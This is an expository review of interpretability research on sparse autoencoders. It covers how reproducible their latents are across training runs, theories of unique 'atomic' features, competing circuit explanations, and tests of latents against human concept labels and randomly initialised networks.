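Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on an MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights. Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 in the other. The researchers therefore paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a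 cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the latents met this standard, which is fairly lenient because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Even with nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs than for Top-k SAEs.

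The unshared latents, or orphans, are not simply noise. Many had automated descriptions that predicted their activity well, though shared latents scored higher on average. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The closest latent in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and was active on stray characters inside words. An accurate description therefore does not show that a second run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

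In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The average is higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the model and dictionary size differed and this study matched latents only by their decoder directions.

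Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to account for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. More training did not eliminate unstable latents, and their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

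Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same low-dimensional region of activation space, though their individual directions differ. To see how this could happen, they built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Many sets of directions can describe the points of a plane about equally well, so each run may settle on a different set. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If the same thing happens in language models, the shared region may be a real part of the network even when no single latent in it is. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains all of them.

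Reconstruction quality, the usual measure of success, does not reveal any of this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents matched the reference by the standard of Paulo and Belrose. That share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. In the same comparison for ReLU SAEs, some of the weaker pairs had little in common. For example, a latent for medical words was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

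### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller parts). They tested completeness by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, using SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the combined dictionary represents it twice.

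Both cases occurred. The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest directions in the 768-latent SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, and the larger SAE's was 13% higher. The smaller SAE was missing this concept rather than representing it more coarsely.

The second SAE behind the "Einstein" example in the previous section was used to test whether latents are atomic. It was trained on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary and had 2,304 latents of its own, about four of which were active for each direction. It broke a rugby latent into parts for sports, leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.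 The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, so latents in large dictionaries looked like combinations of latents in small ones.

The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, and the study covered just two language models and no very large SAEs. Leask and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

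### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues argue that the disagreement between dictionaries is compatible with a single correct set of features. Their theory has one postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. On every input, the activation must exactly equal the weighted sum of M feature directions given in the first section, with at most K features active. The matrix A, whose columns are the directions, must also satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This second condition makes it possible to recover the feature weights from the activation. If two different sets of weights each have at most K nonzero entries, their difference v is nonzero and has at most 2K nonzero entries. The inequality then implies that Av is nonzero, so the two sets produce different activations.

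The uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any other that satisfies the same conditions and also describes every activation exactly. No alternative can do this with fewer than K active features per input. An alternative with fewer than M features in total needs at least 2K active features on some input. One with the same M and K is the same dictionary in a different order. Peng and colleagues therefore call the original dictionary's features atomic. Their theorems have computer-checked proofs.

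The theorem requires every set of K features to occur together in some inputs, with no other features active. Their strengths must also vary freely enough not to fit into a few lower-dimensional spaces. Many human concepts break the first condition. Any input about a Labrador is also about a dog, so a set that contains "Labrador" but not "dog" never occurs on its own.

Peng and colleagues treat such families separately, and there uniqueness holds only in part. Write p for a parent feature such as "dog" and c for a child such as "Labrador". For any λ ≥ 0,

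z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

Both sides give the same activation, with the parent and the child active on the same inputs, but the child's direction depends on λ. The activations therefore determine which inputs are about Labradors, but not which direction an analyst should add to steer the model towards that concept. So the theory supports a label match more firmly than a causal one.

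### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries have far fewer than M latents, and analysts train them on a particular body of text. The second main theorem, the recovery principle, covers such a dictionary if it uses the right K and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. A dictionary of m latents then approximately recovers each feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features after the m-th most common. Larger dictionaries therefore recover the same common features as smaller ones and add rarer ones. The theorem requires that two features sometimes occur apart, since otherwise no method could distinguish them.

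Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who has a very small vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save space. But the person would need a second word, such as "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own, and a third to describe a sidewalk on its own. The words "tree" and "sidewalk" cover all three scenes. A small vocabulary for varied situations thus tends to consist of words from the full vocabulary rather than compounds. If lone trees were extremely rare, "sidewalktree" would still be efficient, which is why the theorem needs its condition on features that occur apart.

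The formal guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the number of latents. Going from 10,000 latents to a million would guarantee only ten times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than is guaranteed.

The theory could explain why runs with different seeds agree on common features and differ on rare ones. The GPT-2 study fits this pattern, since stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The Pythia results fit less well. The rarest latents tended to be orphans, but many other orphans were active more often than the latents all nine runs shared.

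### Three tests on embedding models

The recovery principle leads to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The researchers trained Top-k SAEs on the vectors of 90 million texts, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. They increased the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest.

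The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary persist in all larger ones. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. When the researchers instead matched latents by the texts that activated them, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist.

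The second is that SAEs trained on different texts share features. The researchers compared SAEs trained on Wikipedia-based datasets, on the remaining datasets and on random halves of the collection. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. For comparison, they ran principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%, so similar data alone does not explain the agreement between SAEs.

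The third and most surprising prediction is that a general latent that disappears through splitting or absorption as dictionaries grow should return when they grow further. Peng and colleagues tested this on hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, and at every level, recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries. In the Gemini model, they tracked the latent for words starting with "a". The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words that activated this latent.

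| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each mixing the general direction with the specific one. The largest had both the general and the specific latents. But the dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so dictionary size may matter less here than too strict a limit on active latents.

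That limit may also explain the conflict with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, while the average number active per token stayed between 42 and 44. According to the atomic theory, a large dictionary with too few active latents will contain compounds, which is what Leask and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues found compounds in small dictionaries instead. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 was active on the word "transform", on the Transformers films and on electrical transformers, and the largest dictionary had separate latents for these. However, the two groups used different dictionaries as their standard of what is basic. Treating the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms assumes part of what the theory is meant to establish.

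The results favour the theory over the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but they are not a demanding test of it, because the theory predicts that many features will match without predicting how many. Matches of 26% and 59% therefore both count as successes. Someone who thinks networks have a stable core of features and an arbitrary remainder would expect similar figures.

Tests on embedding models also leave out the most important case, the residual stream of language models, where analysts look for concepts such as deception. Peng and colleagues name it as a natural next step. A residual stream changes from token to token and carries information that later layers use to choose the next word, whereas an embedding summarises a finished text. The three tests also compare only directions and patterns of activity, so they do not establish that changing a recovered feature would change a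 model's behaviour in the expected way.

### What uniqueness depends on

Other theorists prove uniqueness under different assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE recovers the true features fully and uniquely in the extreme case where two or more are almost never active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features can be recovered under a particular statistical model, even when there are more features than dimensions.

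Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, use a simple example to show why some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a network has two activation patterns, u and v, each of which occurs half the time. There might be two equally common concepts, one for each pattern. Or there might be one concept that is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, and a second concept that is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both accounts predict the observed frequencies exactly, but they differ on what v means. More data of the same kind can't show which is right, so choosing between them requires an assumption, such as that a concept always produces the same pattern.

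Even a perfectly repeatable dictionary may not determine which features are active on a given input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct activations equally well while activating different latents. For example, three latents might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 1) equals the sum of the first two, but it also equals 0.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third. Both descriptions are exact and have two active latents. If the second direction is labelled "tennis", whether tennis counts as present on this input depends on which encoder is used.

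Nelson and colleagues therefore require independent runs to agree on both the directions and the activations, apart from order and sign, which can be checked without knowing the true concepts. They prove that activations are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, the data cover the space densely, latents that occur together are distinct enough, and latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Their modified Top-k SAE is more stable than the standard design and has a lower reconstruction error. Among other changes, it allows negative activations, because ordinary SAEs often use two latents for a direction and its opposite.

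A stability result can mislead if the training runs share a starting point. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reported a stability score of only about 0.5 for Top-k SAEs trained on an image model, and proposed a design that keeps latents close to the data, which appeared to be much more stable. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this result to all the runs having started from the same dictionary. Without the common start, the constraint did not improve stability. A similar problem may affect comparisons between Google's published SAEs for different layers of Gemma 2, because the developers told Paulo and Belrose that all of them started from the same seed.

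### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if all runs agreed on the units, there could still be more than one account of how the network computes with them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to examine exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

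Researchers usually begin with either a circuit or an algorithm. Starting from circuits, Méloux and colleagues removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activity, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and searched for neurons that could hold the value of each intermediate step. They tested each location by replacing the step's value with its value from another input and checking whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 locations.

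The raw counts somewhat overstate the problem, since two circuits may differ by a single neuron and many interpretations are variations on one idea. More importantly, two different algorithms passed a strict causal test. A human-readable algorithm can therefore predict the result of every intervention in such a test without being the only one that does.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is some reason to hope that language models, which perform many tasks with the same parts, are more constrained. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that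 these are toy cases, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

Whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique may depend on its purpose. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets us do so reliably may be good enough. If the aim is to find out whether a model reasons as a person would, it matters which of two successful algorithms the model runs.

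In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without having to identify it. This narrower question may be easier to answer. They create variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then compare the internal activations. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as often as it resembles the original. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 1 when the networks are indistinguishable by this test and near 0 when they are easy to tell apart.

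One test of the method used transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six hand-written algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted its entries. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The method also worked on GPT-2 and Pythia language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average congruity was 0.73 within one of these families and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

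This makes it possible to apply an explanation of a small model to a large one that uses the same algorithm, but the explanation has to come from elsewhere. Two networks could have a congruity of 1 and share an algorithm that no person would recognise. For the language models, Sun and Toneva also relied on earlier circuit analyses to know which parts they could safely alter.

### From a unique feature to a human concept

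Peng and colleagues suggest that uniqueness might explain why SAE features make sense to people. If a sparse description allows little choice of concepts, then people and language models may arrive at the same ones because both describe the world sparsely. They point to the Swadesh list of concepts, such as "I", "river", "knee" and "to drink", for which practically every language has a word. They also compared the largest dictionaries of their two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features matched at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5, including features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and a genus of plants called milkvetch.

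This evidence is suggestive at best. Linguists compiled the Swadesh list from basic vocabulary that they expected to find in every language, so it is a poor sample of human concepts in general. People everywhere have knees and need to drink, which would explain these words without any principle about sparse description. The two embedding models both learned from text that people wrote, so they may share a feature for trade tariffs because the writers already had the concept.

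The theorem does not show that a network's features match human concepts, because it concerns only one function f, the network's map from inputs to activations. A different network may have different atoms. A feature can belong to a network's only correct set and still be a property that nobody has a word for. The "my stone" and "your stone" directions in the Othello network were a mild example, since they were easy to name once researchers had thought of them.

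Stable latents tend to be more meaningful to humans. In the GPT-2 study, automated descriptions of stable latents scored higher than those of unstable ones. But these scores are weak evidence, because descriptions of latents from SAEs trained on a network with random weights can also score well, although few of those latents are stable. An unstable latent can also match a human concept. For example, the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations did not reappear in the second run, though a lawyer would find that category ordinary.

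## Tests against human labels and untrained networks

Automated descriptions are written to fit a latent. A stricter test starts with concepts that people have already marked in a set of inputs and checks whether any unit matches them. Bau and colleagues introduced this approach for image networks in 2017 with Network Dissection, which uses images in which people have outlined and named objects, parts and materials. For each unit, the method finds the regions of each image where the unit is most active and compares them with the outlined regions for every concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. The method names the unit after its best-scoring concept if that score passes a threshold. Recent tests of SAEs refine this kind of label match.

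### Matching latents to labelled birds and objects

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. The labels came from two public collections. CUB has bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO has everyday scenes labeled with 80 kinds of object. The SAEs had 128 to 4,096 latents, far fewer than SAEs for language models have.

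The researchers recorded only whether each latent was on or off for each image and compared this with the labels using F1. They deliberately ignored activation strength. If a latent means one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active, they count that as a failure to separate the two concepts.

The simplest method pairs each attribute with the latent that has the highest F1 score for it. But feature splitting can spread an attribute over several latents, so that none matches it well alone. Klotz and colleagues therefore designed a second method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which selects a small group of latents and counts the attribute as detected if any of them is active.

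An invented example shows how it works. Suppose 100 images show a bird with a striped breast, and three latents are active as follows.

| Latent | Striped images | Other images | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 40, none shared with A | 0 | 0.57 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 0.71 |
| A or B | 90 | 0 | 0.95 |

Choosing by F1 would give latent C, which is active on 80 birds without stripes. The coalition method chooses by F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, because other latents in the coalition can make up for one latent's low recall. Latent A has an F0.5 of 0.83 and C has 0.61, so the method picks A first. It then sets aside the 50 images that A covers and picks the latent that best fits the remaining 50, which is B. Adding C would lower the coalition's F1 from 0.95 to 0.71, so the method stops at two latents.

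Large dictionaries have an unfair advantage in such a test because more latents give them more chances to match a label by luck. Even an untrained SAE matched the labels better as its dictionary grew, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score.

On this adjusted score, coalitions of up to three latents did better than single latents for every SAE design. Combining the latents with the highest individual scores worked badly, because they tended to duplicate each other. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents, ten latents chosen this way scored 0.16 on COCO, while the coalition method scored 0.40 using at most ten. When coalitions could include up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five.

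All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, so the image models' activations contained information about the attributes that the latents did not isolate. The latent that best matched "sports ball" in one dictionary responded to tennis in general, and one of its four top images showed no ball. Latents matched to orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts. For purple underparts, which are rare in the collection, none of the top four images was correct. For striped breasts, the score counted one top image as an error by the latent because the annotators had failed to mark a striped bird as striped.

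### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent for tennis can be mistaken for a latent for balls because the two usually occur together. To tell such latents apart, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. In the bird pairs, a plain breast might become spotted while the rest of the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In the scene pairs, one kind of object disappears. After checks, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. They inspected every scene pair by hand and rejected 36% of those that an automatic check had passed. They did not inspect every bird pair, and estimate that about 10% of the uninspected ones contain errors.

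They then measured whether the matched latents responded to the edit. For an added attribute, a pair counts +1 if the coalition switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it doesn't change. Removed attributes are scored the same way, so the correct response is −1. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. Suppose the coalitions for added attributes switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, and those for removed attributes switch off in 50% and on in 10%. The score is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95. A perfect score is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove things.

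The effect of dictionary size depended on the SAE design. These are the results for CLIP on birds:

| Design | Label match | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 latents, then falls | Follows the label match |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256, then falls | Follows the label match |
| Top-k | Rises up to 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable |

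On scenes, label match improved with dictionary size for all four SAE designs and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. The response to edits also improved up to that point, but then declined for every design except Matryoshka, whose scores were lower overall. Across all the SAEs, a better label match was correlated with a better response to edits on birds. On scenes, the two were almost unrelated for coalitions and negatively related for single latents.

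Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes offer the best compromise. This is a reasonable conclusion from the CLIP results, but the decline was milder for DINOv2, and the Matryoshka SAE's response to bird edits kept improving up to the largest size. Overfitting may also contribute to the results for birds, where the reconstruction error of two designs rose as their dictionaries grew. It is a less likely explanation for scenes, where reconstruction improved even as the response to edits got worse.

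The researchers also found that the coalitions for attributes they had not edited changed in 12% of cases on scenes and 21% on birds. They call these rates low, but 21% is a lot for an auditor who needs to know exactly which property a latent tracks. The experiments test only the input side of a causal match, since the researchers edited the images and never the latents.

### Comparing SAEs with dictionaries of known concepts

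Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested the output side in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (ICLR 2025). They studied how GPT-2 small completes the previous section's sentences about John, Mary and the drink. The concepts that matter for this task are known, and include which name occurs twice, which occurs once and which comes first. The researchers used labelled examples to compute a direction for each value of these concepts, which gave them a dictionary built from human concepts.

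This dictionary approximated the model's activations well, and editing activations with it changed the model's answers as expected. SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence or on general web text also had interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the answers. Sometimes a concept that affected the answer had no clear latent because another concept had a slightly larger magnitude. Sometimes a yes-or-no concept split into many latents that were harder to interpret.

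This comparison helps show whether a concept missing from an SAE is also missing from the network. Here the network represented the concepts in a form that people could edit, so the shortfall came from the SAEs. However, the test requires a task whose relevant concepts are already known, and researchers had studied this task in unusual detail.

### Hierarchies of concepts

People also arrange concepts in hierarchies, with tennis under sport and tennis rackets under tennis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such hierarchies in six SAE designs trained on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image representations of Google's Gemma-4 E2B. For most designs, they linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was usually active when the child was. They used 500,000 images to find the links and another 500,000 to evaluate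 them. The table gives averages over three training runs for four of the designs on CLIP.

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents with children | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchy fixed in advance | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

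Even the ordinary Top-k SAE thus had latents that formed sensible families, although its training did not encourage this. This is consistent with Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary has no latent that is active only when some other latent is, because that result rules out only perfect nesting, and a link in these hierarchies allows exceptions.

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels, except in the Matryoshka design that requires good reconstructions at several sparsity levels. The design of Bussmann and colleagues, which nests dictionary sizes instead, mostly learned broad latents with no clear order from general to specific. Fixing the hierarchy in advance ensured that parent and child latents were active together, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents.

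Grandien and colleagues also identified a softer form of absorption, in which a parent latent can stay active alongside its child but grow weaker as the child grows stronger. A person would expect the opposite, since strong evidence of a tennis serve is also strong evidence of tennis. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but still showed this effect.

Some of the families look like human categories and others don't. One SAE for CLIP had a parent latent for birds, with a chicken latent below it and roosters, hens and eggs below that. The bird family also included angels, presumably because of their wings. Another parent latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which are linked mainly by the English word "pool". CLIP learned from captions, so its latents can group things that share a word even when a person would separate the concepts. The study's measures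 compare images by their similarity inside an image model, so they can't show whether a family makes sense to people. The researchers recommend having people inspect the families as well.

### The latents that account for most of the activity

Averaging a score over a dictionary gives every latent the same weight, although some are far more active than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 SAEs for language models, most with thousands of latents. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input.

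They propose that a dictionary should provide "atomic interpretable units". Latents and concepts should match one to one, with no concept missing and no latent unused, and only a few latents should be active at once. The atoms in Peng and colleagues' atomic theory, by contrast, need not mean anything to people.

Zhang and Wang sorted the latents of each SAE into quarters by their average share of the total activation. A language model then read each latent's description and ranked three texts by how strongly they would activate it. The rankings were correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with one time in six by guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven designs showed no significant gap, but it persisted when the researchers compared latents that were active equally often. In 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, where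 no language model had to judge the result, the dominant latents were also less likely to be active within a single concept.

The dominant quarter also contained more near-duplicates. In the median SAE, its latents had 1.64 times as many close neighbours in direction as the average latent. Latents with similar directions can still be active on different inputs, which the researchers call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessive forms such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Adding either direction where neither latent was active raised the model's score for the word "aim" by a similar amount, 0.56 for one and 0.61 for the other.

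The effects of these two latents on the model suggest something closer to one concept that the SAE has divided by context, whereas matching them by label would give two grammatical concepts. This is one pair and one target word, but it is a clear case where label matching and causal matching give different results.

### Different scores and human raters

Researchers often use measures that require no labels, such as sparsity, reconstruction quality or the similarity of the images that activate a latent. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether these measures agree, using all 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three image models and three image collections. They also adapted a standard description score from text to images. For this score, a language model uses a latent's description to predict where the latent will be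 active.

The SAEs reconstructed between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their average description scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Most of the measures correlated no more than moderately with each other. The description score was not closely related even to the Monosemanticity Score, which is also meant to capture interpretability and measures how similar a latent's activating images are. Whether one SAE seems more interpretable than another can therefore depend on which measure the researchers chose. A low description score can also result from poor captions, because the language model was given captions of small image patches, not the images.

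In the same study, 16 people looked at images that activated a latent, wrote down what they thought it responded to, and predicted its activity on new images. The test covered only two latents.

| Latent | People's average score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Most participants identified the right concept but had more trouble with the predictions. Across 14 images, the people's scores and the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The scores tended to agree, but the study was too small to establish how closely.

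Few studies of this kind exist for image SAEs. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that most evaluations leave out human participants. They name one exception, in which Pach and colleagues checked the Monosemanticity Score against people's judgements. Grandien and colleagues mention another, in which Wittenmayer and colleagues asked users to assess hierarchies of latents. For language models, Bills and colleagues compared automated descriptions with human judgements in 2023 and found good agreement. Most evidence that latents match human concepts comes instead from labels that people made for other purposes, or from a language model used in place of a person.

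### Networks that have learned nothing

A good score means little if a network with random weights gets one too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a well-known neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, several interpretability methods, including probes, SAEs and even some causal analyses, have produced similar artefacts by giving plausible explanations of untrained networks.

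In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each model. One version had the model's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted the latents' activity.

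In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found earlier in a one-layer model. In a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it appeared, the descriptions did little better than chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. In an ordinary random network, "tennis" always starts from the same vector, and the layers above transform that vector in a fixed way. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word although the network has learned nothing about the sport. More generally, suppose the inputs are already sparse combinations of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is mostly zero. A layer that multiplies them by a random matrix W produces

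Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries of z are active, although the directions are new. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps may make activations even easier to describe sparsely. They do not determine which of these effects explains the results for transformers.

Some latents thus match a human concept because the text already contains the concept in an easily recognisable form. These matches are real, but they are not evidence of what the network learned. Trained networks may still have concepts of their own, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that they have none.

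One measure did separate trained from random networks. It was the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is higher when the activation is spread more widely. A latent active only on "tennis" has an entropy of zero, while one equally active on "tennis", "racket", "serve" and "Wimbledon" has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models. It stayed low in random models because most latents there responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not establish an abstract concept, because the control with constantly changing word vectors had high entropy in every layer and its latents were close to meaningless.

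### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one variant, the latent directions were random and fixed. In a second, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. In a third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust each latent's threshold and direction but not the pattern it responded to.

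The second variant did almost as well as a normal SAE. With BatchTopK, its average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE. The researchers also ran a causal test by replacing some latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. Normal SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on this test at the higher L0 settings, and the second variant reached 0.78.

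These results are less damaging than they first appear, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. If r is the random starting direction and t is a tennis direction perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to

0.8r + 0.6t

This vector has length one and satisfies the limit, but its cosine with the tennis direction is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So a latent can stay "near" its random start and still move well toward the tennis direction. Training can also freely change when the latent is active through its encoder, and a description score mainly tests when the latent is active.

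The stricter variants fell further behind. A normal JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for the version with fixed random directions and 60% for the one with a fixed random encoder. The two fixed variants of BatchTopK scored about 0.6 on the causal test. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the latents had description scores above 0.7. Description scores therefore distinguish a trained SAE from one whose latents respond to random patterns.

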